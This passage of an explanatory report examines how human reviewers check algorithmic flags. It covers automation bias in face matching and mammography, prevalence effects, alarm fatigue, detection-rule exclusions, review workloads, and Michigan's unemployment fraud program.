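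Loosening the software to make the reviewer's job easier would be a mistake. Between the loosest and strictest settings in the study, the number of false matches falls about a hundredfold, while the share of them that people accept rises only two and a half times, so far fewer get past both the software and the reviewer at the strict setting. At the highest threshold in the invented example, the system produces 40 true flags and ten false ones. A reviewer who upholds 67% of the true flags and 21% of the false ones would leave 27 true flags and two false ones. This would raise precision from 80% to 93%, but it would also clear 13 guilty people to spare eight innocent ones. An institution that tightens its software should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than before.

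Even when algorithms have similar error rates, people may accept false matches from some more often than from others. The four algorithms had similar error rates, but the share of false matches that people accepted at the strictest setting varied from about 17% to 29%.

Checking a list of candidates is a different task from checking one pair. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises research in which professional examiners compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs out of more than a million. They identified the right person about 70% of the time. The software that selected the photographs was older, and newer software finds closer look-alikes. In another experiment, Australian government face examiners checked lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates, and longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches.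 In one American wrongful arrest, the list had 243 candidates.

### What the machine's verdict changes

Most reviewers know the machine's output before they examine a case. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It could work by making people look less carefully or accept weaker evidence.

For faces, the second explanation has better support. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed hundreds of volunteers pairs of faces labelled "match" or "no match". The labels changed how much resemblance people needed before saying "same person", by a full step on the answer scale, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. Labels that supposedly came from a human had a similar effect, even though the volunteers said they trusted the algorithm more.

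Every case in the queue has already been flagged, so this shift affects true and false flags alike. Suppose that, at the strictest setting, knowing about the flag makes the volunteers in the 2026 study accept 80% of genuine matches instead of 67%. If they remain equally good at telling faces apart, the usual statistical model of such judgements implies that they will also accept about 34% of false matches instead of 21%. They uphold more true flags, but their likelihood ratio drops from 3.2 to 2.3, so each flag they uphold is weaker evidence of guilt.

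A numerical score seems to influence people less than a label does, at least in one experiment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 Americans to act as face examiners and compare a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that a computer search had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face scored 98 looked most like the robber, rating it 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.2 for the face scored 84. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face scored 98 and 33.6% the face scored 84.

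Irrelevant facts about the candidates did affect the choice. In a search with different faces, the researchers again assigned histories at random. One man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison during the robbery, and a third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions. Another 26% chose the man who had been in prison during the robbery, which suggests that many were not reading closely, and only 21 of the 149 participants passed an attention check. The comparison between scores and histories is also imperfect, because the faces with scores were all white and the faces with histories were all black.

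Every candidate in both searches was innocent, and participants could answer "none of them", yet 74% accused somebody when they saw scores and 57% when they saw histories. No group saw the faces alone, so we can't tell how many of those accusations the extra information caused.

Professional examiners can be swayed too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of computerised fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it really matched.

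### A detector score that lowered the mark

A flag can also change how a reviewer sees the evidence that might disprove it. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language course paper, along with a report from an invented detector that rated either 7% or 87% of the text as AI-written. Half the reports also highlighted four rather formulaic sentences in red, with wording that suggested a closer look.

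| Report the teachers saw | Average mark out of 100 | Rating of the paper's logic, out of 7 | Willingness to intervene, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Intervening meant asking the student to revise the paper, reminding them of the rules on AI, or asking how they had written it. A teacher can reasonably ask more questions after seeing a high score, if the detector is any good. The teachers also gave lower marks for originality, which is defensible if they believed a machine wrote the paper, and for logic, which is harder to defend because the logic of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Red highlighting lowered the mark by another nine points when the detector's score was high but made no significant difference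 when the score was low, so the teachers seem to have treated ordinary sentences as evidence for a suspicion they already had.

The experiment used only one paper, which the researchers had written themselves, and the marks had no consequences for a student. Only 16 of the teachers had used such a detector before. No group marked the paper without a report, so the difference in marks may come partly from the 7% score raising them, not just from the 87% score lowering them. Still, the result matters for any institution that counts its reviewer as a second test. A teacher who reads an essay knowing the detector's score is partly repeating the detector's judgement, so the formula for combining two independent tests overstates what the review adds.

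### Wrong "suspicious" marks and wrong "normal" ones

The best-known figures on automation bias come from mammograms (breast X-rays). Many accounts of these figures combine false flags, where software marks a healthy woman's scan as suspicious, with missed cases, where it marks a scan with cancer as normal. Someone who checks only flags would never see the missed cases.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories that guide what doctors do next. Each scan came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Beginners chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced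 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those numbers show that the readers were susceptible to wrong advice, but they do not measure how much harm it does in a clinic. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how readers would have rated the same scans without one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the system was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The headline figures also combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low.

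Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false flags separately in a Munich experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly flagged a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

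Without the software, the three trainees rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" at the falsely marked places in 19 of 30 readings. With the false marks in view, they did so in only seven, and their recommendations for a further MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced specialists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. The software also raised the trainees' hit rate from 69% to 100% and helped all groups read faster. However, the design encouraged trust in the software, because readers first saw five examples in which it was right and were told to look at its marks before the plain images.

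*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of the two kinds of mistake. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with commercial software. Of the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% alone and 39% with the software. Of the 14 healthy scans that it wrongly marked, they correctly cleared a median of 21% alone and 39% with the software.

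One scan from the experiment, which appears in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it as suspicious without the software, but only two did when they could see the software's three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The software displayed everything that scored 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured readers. Practice is another possible reason, because everyone read the scans without the software first. The eye-tracking results do not suggest that readers were looking harder. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks.

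Even with that improvement, the typical reader rejected fewer than half of the false flags. Before seeing any marks, the typical reader found something suspicious on 79% of the healthy scans that the software had wrongly flagged, and with the marks the figure was still 61%. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, and this may partly explain the readers' suspicion. But the result fits the face experiment. Cases that software gets wrong can also be hard for people, even experienced specialists who have not seen the software's marks.

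### Experience and training

More experienced doctors are better at resisting false flags. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on invented written cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate for a harmless lump was wrongly high, junior trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 76% when the estimate was right. Senior trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, chose the right step 92% of the time whether the estimate was right or wrong. Across all the cases, the senior trainees' median confidence in the estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

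The table compares the effects of wrongly suspicious advice in the three experiments that report them by experience.

| Experiment and measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: readings of "certainly not present", without and with false marks | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: right next step for harmless lumps, with correct and wrongly high estimates | 76% → 48% | no such group | 92% → 92% |
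| Dratsch and colleagues: index of how far readers followed suggestions that were too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The groups are small. Kim and colleagues had three readers at each level, and Dratsch and colleagues had five in their top group, who averaged nearly 11 years of reading mammograms, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But the three results agree, and the experienced British readers also coped better with false marks than with missing ones.

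It is uncertain how far this applies outside medicine. Radiologists train for years to make the same judgement as the software, but few people who review facial matches have trained that way. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, note that highly trained facial examiners reliably beat novices, but other professionals who compare faces at work can be no better than novices. Stewart and Kukucka think experience helps only if people find out whether their decisions were right. They also cite a study in which misleading background information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

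Stewart and Kukucka report that, according to a 2023 US government audit, only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition software had completed any formal training. Even teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course did not prevent this harm, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm, because all the doctors had taken the course.

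### Judging before seeing the score

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the machine's score. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores until reviewers have done this, and requiring them to note any later change of mind. The record lets a supervisor see when the score has changed a reviewer's decision. Experiments offer much less support for the idea that recording an opinion first stops people from following bad advice.

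AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and saw the software's suggestion either before or after making their own judgment. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct opinion for it in 33.9% when they judged first. Both figures include suggestions that were too high and suggestions that were too low.

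Both rates fell to about 17% when readers saw heatmaps of the parts of the image the software had relied on. The improvement may be smaller for real software mistakes. The researchers altered the suggestion but did not report altering the heatmap, so the two may have visibly conflicted. When software makes its own mistake, the heatmap would normally match it. The readers also saw the heatmaps only on their third pass through the same scans.

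Hua and colleagues found much the same with faces. Their 129 participants judged each pair, saw the verdict of a simulated system, and answered again. When the system was wrong, their second answers were less accurate than their first. This was a hard test of human judgement, because the faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds and participants, unlike a reviewer with a file, could not look again before changing their answer.

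In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people could choose whether to see the system's verdict on each pair of faces, and they asked for it about a quarter of the time. Overall, they were no more accurate than when the verdict was always on the screen, because they tended to follow advice they had asked for and missed correct advice by not asking.

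Showing people the system's confidence level may not help much either, although Dratsch suggested it as a safeguard in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Kokje and colleagues review three studies that showed people similarity scores for faces, and the scores didn't make people less likely to accept a wrong verdict in any of them.

In these face experiments, following the machine was usually sensible. Hua and colleagues' system was right 92.3% of the time, while people comparing unfamiliar faces typically make mistakes in 20% to 30% of cases. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person working with such a system did worse than the system alone, and only a relatively skilled group did better. But half of the pairs in Hua and colleagues' test were genuine, so 12 of every 13 "match" verdicts were true. In the invented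 example, only one flag in 112 is true, so reviewers who trusted the software as much would accept many false flags, even if it looked just as accurate on a balanced test.

Even when the score is hidden, a reviewer knows that the system flagged every case in the queue. To remove that clue, an institution would have to mix in unflagged cases. Stewart and Kukucka similarly suggest adding to facial searches the faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as look-alikes who died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, so the institution would also learn how often its examiners accuse the wrong person.

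## How many flags can a staff check, and what do false ones do to their judgement?

Checking the 10,089 flags in the invented example takes 2,522 hours at 15 minutes a flag. One full-time reviewer working 1,600 hours a year would need more than a year and a half. A reviewer who upholds 90% of true flags would find 81 guilty people in that time, or one for every 31 hours of checking.

### What each true case costs

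The general formula is:

hours per guilty person upheld = hours per flag ÷ (precision × reviewer's hit rate)

The table applies it to the four thresholds used earlier, with the same reviewer.

| Threshold | Flags | Guilty people upheld | Total hours at 15 minutes a flag | Hours per guilty person at 5 minutes | At 15 minutes | At 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,089 | 81 | 2,522 | 10.4 | 31 | 125 |
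| Higher | about 1,080 | 72 | 270 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Higher still | about 160 | 54 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Highest | about 50 | 36 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The first increase in the threshold cuts the review time per guilty person found to about an eighth, while shortening each check from 15 minutes to five cuts it only to a third. These averages understate the time needed to find the last few cases. The original threshold produces 9,009 more flags than the next one up, and checking them finds nine more guilty people, at 250 hours each. A police force might spend that long to find a murderer, but a benefit agency could hardly justify it for a small overpayment.

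The table assumes that a flag takes equally long to check at every threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that the false matches that remain at a strict face-recognition setting are harder for people to spot, so flags may take longer to check at stricter thresholds.

Real checks can be much shorter than 15 minutes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an American state where experienced staff checked the income details of food-benefit cases in under five minutes each. Checking other parts of the file as well would have taken about 7.5 minutes. The paper simulates software that points staff to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. It assumes that each flag takes five minutes to check, 80% of flags are right, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. Each corrected error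 then takes about eight minutes of staff time. In the invented example, the same five-minute check would take over ten hours per guilty person, almost entirely because so few of the flags are true. Nobody has yet shown that software can reach 80% precision on these food-benefit cases.

### When flags arrive faster than staff clear them

Suppose the institution screens its million people every year and employs one reviewer, who can check 6,400 flags a year at 15 minutes each. Each year 3,689 flags are left over. If they stay in the queue, a new flag waits seven months for review by the end of the first year, and nearly 14 months by the end of the second. An innocent person whose payments stop until the review goes without them for that whole time, even if the reviewer clears the flag in a minute.

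The institution could shorten each check to nine and a half minutes. This is the least visible way to cope, because the institution could still truthfully say that a person examines every flag. But hurried reviewers may rely more on the software, as Hua and colleagues found with face matching.

It could also leave some flags unread. If it picks the 6,400 at random, the unread flags will include about 33 of the 90 true ones. If the reviewer works down from the highest score, they will include only about four. Closing the whole lowest band automatically saves nearly 90% of the work but discards ten true flags. Working by score is clearly better, provided the scores separate guilty from innocent people as well as the institution believes. The institution would have to check a random sample of the low-scoring flags to find out.

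### Volumes that no staff could read

Official and scholarly figures from three fields show how far real volumes exceed what people could check at this pace.

Banks and other businesses file suspicious activity reports to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, about possible crimes such as money laundering. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American service for reporting the sexual exploitation of children online. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). In computer security, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements of between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at one security operations centre, the team that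 watches an organisation's network.

| Source of flags or reports | Number a year | Hours at 15 minutes each | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports, US | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 750 |
| CyberTipline reports | 21.3 million | 5.3 million | 3,300 |
| One security operations centre | 8.8 to 49 million | 2.2 to 12 million | 1,400 to 7,600 |

The last two columns are hypothetical. According to NCMEC, the CyberTipline reports from technology companies alone contained 61.8 million files. More than 26 million of those files were videos. Spending ten seconds on each file would take 172,000 hours.

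Only 0.01% of the alerts at the security centre were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. About 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% correctly matched a rule but had an innocent business explanation. Security analysts call this last kind a benign trigger and keep the term "false alarm" for an alert with no security event behind it, but both take up their time.

American investigators cope with the financial reports largely by searching them. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of the database that holds these reports and other filings, such as reports of large cash transactions. Of the investigations opened that year by the criminal branch of the US tax service, 88.6% concerned somebody who already appeared in a filing, but only 11.7% began with one. An investigator who looks up a person already under suspicion starts from a far higher base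 rate than a reviewer who reads reports in the order they arrive.

FinCEN publishes FBI figures linking about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4%, to people under investigation in five of the FBI's programmes. This percentage doesn't measure the reports' precision, because many other agencies use them and an unused report may still be true. But the government thinks banks send too many, and banks have reason to do so because a missed report can bring a fine. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary filings, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*.

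### Rules that silence alerts

Security teams often respond to a noisy rule by narrowing it. If a backup program keeps setting off an alert, an analyst adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from flagging that program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of such changes in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that feeds many commercial and free security products. They found 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years.

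One rule raised an alert when somebody deleted or disabled certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's antivirus program. Upgrades to the antivirus program remove and restore its tasks, so every upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022, a maintainer excluded all such changes made by a machine's own account. The fix was sensible, but the rule has no expiry or review date.

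An exclusion also removes the usual reason for reconsidering it, because people revisit a rule when it fires too often, and the excluded activity no longer makes it fire. The importance of the rule appears to make no difference. Among exclusions on rules that were the collection's only defence against a particular method of attack, 63 of 71 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules that overlapped with others. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file paths, and so avoid triggering the rule, just by choosing the right file name.

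SigmaHQ's volunteers serve many organisations, so a company that tunes rules for its own network may behave differently. The counts come from an automated test for exclusions, which had 83% precision when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Errors of that size could not plausibly reverse a five-to-one ratio.

An exclusion works like a higher threshold for the activity it covers. It stops false flags, but real cases can also go unflagged without anyone noticing. Benefit agencies and banks that write similar exceptions could give each one an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

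### Missing what is rare

Exclusions and automatic closure lose true cases before anyone looks at them. Reviewers can also lose true cases while looking straight at them.

People miss a larger share of true cases when few of the cases they examine are true. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), after testing people on imitation images of airport baggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A reviewer sees only flagged cases, so the relevant share of true cases is the system's precision. In the invented example that is 0.9%, close to the 1% in Wolfe's rarest condition.

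*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand more evidence before saying yes when targets are rare. Their threshold for saying yes rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, but nearly all the evidence shows a shift in the same direction.

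This shift protects innocent people. Suppose the invented reviewer becomes more cautious and misses 30% of true flags instead of 10%, but remains just as good at telling true flags from false ones. Under the usual statistical model, the share of false flags upheld falls from 10% to about 2%. The reviewer now upholds 63 true flags instead of 81, and about 207 false ones instead of 1,000, so the share of upheld flags that are true rises from 7.5% to 23%. A reviewer who wanted only to minimise mistakes would be stricter still, upholding about 26 true flags and nine false ones. Whether the prevalence effect is a fault depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false accusation. People who work in airport security and cancer screening worry about it because a missed bomb or tumour can kill.

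Adding reviewers does not necessarily reduce the share of true flags that are missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. When most people would miss a case, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it. Requiring unanimity would be far worse, because two independent reviewers who each missed 51% of true flags would both uphold only 24% of them.

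The effect also appears to work in reverse among doctors. Three Swedish breast radiologists read the screening mammograms of 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Nobody told the readers how common cancer was. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and about 2% of the healthy ones for further tests. The new readers recalled 81% and 33%, so their likelihood ratio was about 2.5, compared with nearly 40 originally. Part of the gap probably arose because the new readers were different people and could not see earlier scans or medical histories. Even so, an institution that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the cases are true should not expect the same hit or false-alarm rates from them at work.

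### Whether reviewers learn they were right

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people who learned after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback considerably increased the shift towards "no". When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that "no" was correct, so people come to expect that the next case won't contain a target either.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories broaden their idea of what they are looking for as real examples become scarce. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A fraud investigator who hardly ever sees fraud might start to treat untidy paperwork as suspicious. The evidence is mixed in tasks closer to a reviewer's work. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online test with pictures of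 skin lesions, where the usual prevalence effect disappeared without feedback and the reversal was not statistically significant. In research on blood cells that Caruso and colleagues review, feedback made both experts and novices more cautious when cancer cells were rare, and neither group shifted significantly without it.

Reviewers can carry the habit over to other work. In the skin-lesion test, people who had just finished a batch with few cancers and constant feedback remained more reluctant to call a lesion cancerous in the next batch. A reviewer who spends the morning clearing a poor system's flags may therefore be too quick to clear a better one's in the afternoon.

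Reviewers at many institutions get little or no feedback, because nobody investigates cleared flags and the outcome of an upheld flag may take months to emerge. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the prevalence effect in these jobs.

### Alarms that people stop trusting

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or less often, to alarms after too many false ones. It partly reflects people's judgement of how far to trust the alarm. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises research which found that people who know an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tend to respond to about that share of its alarms.

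Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot check them. If a quarter are true, responding to a random quarter gives the right answer 62.5% of the time, while ignoring them all gives it 75% of the time. A reviewer in the invented example who upheld 0.9% of flags at random would accuse about 90 people, of whom probably no more than one would be guilty. Some people who cannot check alarms either obey them all or ignore them all. People who can check alarms do so more often when the alarms are unreliable, and they take longer.

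The experiment tested 51 volunteers, many of them computing students, on 50 simulated security alerts. Each alert concerned an account that somebody had used in two distant cities within a short time. In one group, half the alerts were false, and in the other, 86% were. The second group took 40% longer, and their median precision (the share of the alerts they upheld that were real) was 33%, compared with 80% in the first group. The median hit rates (the share of real alerts that were upheld) were nearly the same, at 86% and 83%.

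The base rate explains most or all of the drop in precision, which the paper treats as a loss of performance. If the first group had worked through the second group's alerts with its own average error rates, its precision would have been about 39%. The second group's average was 42%, and both groups gave the right answer about three-quarters of the time. So a large share of false alerts took up these volunteers' time without clearly harming their judgement. They worked for less than an hour and received no feedback, so this is a weak test of how months of false alarms affect people. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people got worse at finding malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

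### Too many cleared or too many upheld

Research on automation bias predicts that reviewers will uphold too many false flags, while research on the prevalence effect and alarm fatigue predicts that they will clear too many true ones. Both predictions can be correct because they apply under different conditions.

Reviewers have most reason to follow software that has usually been right in their experience, as it was in Hua and colleagues' face test. Those who learn that 111 of every 112 flags are false have good reason to stop trusting them. But reviewers who have heard that the system is 99% accurate, and never learn how cases turn out, may go on trusting it for years. Staff using the same poor system could therefore uphold too many flags if they get no feedback and clear too many if they do. This is an inference from separate experiments, but an institution could test it by sending case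 outcomes to half of its staff.

When most flags are true, the two tendencies reinforce each other. False flags are then rare, so reviewers are likely to miss them. In the experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, when 90% of the cells in a batch were cancerous, students called more than half of the healthy ones cancerous. *You shall not pass* reports a similar effect when people checked faces against identity cards, where they accepted a match on less evidence as fakes became rarer. Nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts identified the right person, so an officer there has reason to believe the next one, both because the system is reliable and because of long experience of correct alerts.

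The Swedish radiologists showed that software can counteract the effect of a batch's composition. They later read the same scans with a commercial system whose threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Their recalls of healthy women fell from 33% to 14%, and their hit rate fell from 81% to 75%. They had moved part of the way towards the software's settings, and they found 23 fewer cancers than they had without it.

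### Planted cases and other remedies

Several remedies for the prevalence effect have failed in the laboratory. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. This method interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

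Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the same idea with students looking for rare letters on a screen. Scattering known targets through the work raised the hit rate for real ones (from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment), with hardly any false alarms.

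Planting targets mostly helped the students learn to spot similar ones. When 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% of another, the hit rate for the more common kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The change for the other kind, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. A benefit agency that planted copies of last year's frauds would probably get better at catching similar frauds but improve little at catching new kinds.

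Planted cases also take time. Raising the share of true flags in the invented example from 0.9% to 10% would require about 1,020 planted cases, which would take 255 extra hours to check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve the hit rate beyond what a second reader achieved. That result doesn't show whether they would help an institution that cannot afford a second reader.

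Some researchers have instead given people false feedback, telling them they had missed targets that were never there. This makes people say yes more often, but in one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses made them say yes too often. An institution that did this would be deceiving its staff into accusing more innocent people.

Correcting the answers afterwards looks more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a contest on a medical labelling platform, where participants judged a mix of unlabelled cells, 20% of them cancerous, and cells with known answers. When half of the known cells were cancerous instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancers among the unlabelled cells but raised more false alarms. The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and checked these estimates against the known cells.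 The groups' estimates were too low. In one set of results, about three-quarters of the cells they rated between 29% and 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. Adjusting for this reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for ordinary votes, and kept false alarms at about 3%.

The adjustment needs enough known true cases to show how far the estimates are off. A random sample of 1,000 flags from the invented example would contain only nine true ones, so the institution would have to plant more. It would also need to plant known false flags, because testing staff only on guilty cases teaches them to uphold flags. With both kinds, it could measure each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but this would take time. Even after 50 planted true flags, a reviewer who upheld 45 could have a real hit rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

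## What happened when benefit agencies had staff check computer flags?

An agency can learn how well its reviewers did by reopening old decisions, even if it never tested them with planted cases. Michigan's unemployment agency reopened 62,784 fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015, when it used a computer program to identify fraud and impose penalties. It reversed 85% of the findings the program had made alone and 44% of those the program had referred to an investigator. Ten years later, British tax officials stopped child benefit payments to about 23,800 families flagged from travel records as living abroad. Staff made each decision, and more than 14,000 of the families turned out to be entitled to the money.

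### Michigan's 85%, 44% and 93%

The program decided 40,195 of the Michigan cases itself, from the information it held, and passed the other 22,589 to an investigator. Nobody in either group had appealed. These figures, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), give a precision of about 15% for the program's own findings and 56% for those that involved an investigator. Across both groups, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70%.

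Many accounts give the error rate as 93%, a figure from an earlier review of 22,427 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it in December 2016, when the state had re-examined only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The computer alone had decided the cases reviewed in 2016, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), so the 93% does not measure the accuracy of the agency's staff.

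The 93% is also consistent with the later 85%. If the 40,195 cases included the 22,427, the agency reversed 93% of those 22,427 (about 20,900) and about 75% of the remaining 17,800 (about 13,300). These figures are approximate because the agency's counts changed during the review. In May 2017 it said staff had been involved in about 28,000 cases, but by August it counted 22,589.

### Did the investigators help?

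Both groups contain only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so 85% is the share of flags that were wrong without an investigator, and 44% is the share that were wrong after an investigator had upheld them. If the two groups of flags had been alike at the start, the investigators' likelihood ratio would have been about 7, not far below the invented reviewer's 9.

But the groups may have differed, because nobody assigned the cases at random. If the program referred the cases with the strongest evidence, many of those findings would have held up without an investigator. If it referred the most doubtful ones, the ratio understates how well the investigators did. The figures also leave out the flags that investigators cleared, so they can't show how many real frauds were wrongly cleared.

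Many of the mistakes that investigators missed came from averaging wages over a quarter. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with staff involvement, and 72% of those findings had relied on such averages. Suppose somebody earned $6,500 in ten weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the last three weeks of the quarter. Spreading the total over all 13 weeks makes it look as if they earned $500 a week while claiming to have no wages. Anyone who relies on the same quarterly total will make the same mistake, just as every reviewer in the invented example upholds the 500 deceptive files.

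The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. On review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which it said employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the reversed cases may therefore have been real fraud that the agency could no longer prove. Another 15% of the reversals came after a conversation with the claimant produced new information, and in 7.5% the agency already had the information, which had arrived after its decision.

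### Overpaid, but not fraudulent

Whether a Michigan flag was false depends on whether it is judged as a finding of overpayment or of fraud. According to the agency, most of the reversals concerned people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If that is right, at least 65% of the 62,784 flags involved an overpayment, although only 30% were upheld as fraud. The program would have been fairly precise at finding overpayments, but Michigan used it to accuse people of fraud. The state fund that held the resulting penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

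The agency had an interest in describing its mistakes this way. A quarterly average cannot show that somebody was overpaid in a particular week or that they lied. The agency's own earlier figures also give some reason to doubt its description, but they cover only cases with staff involvement. Most of the reversals were in cases without it, so the description and the figures can both be true.

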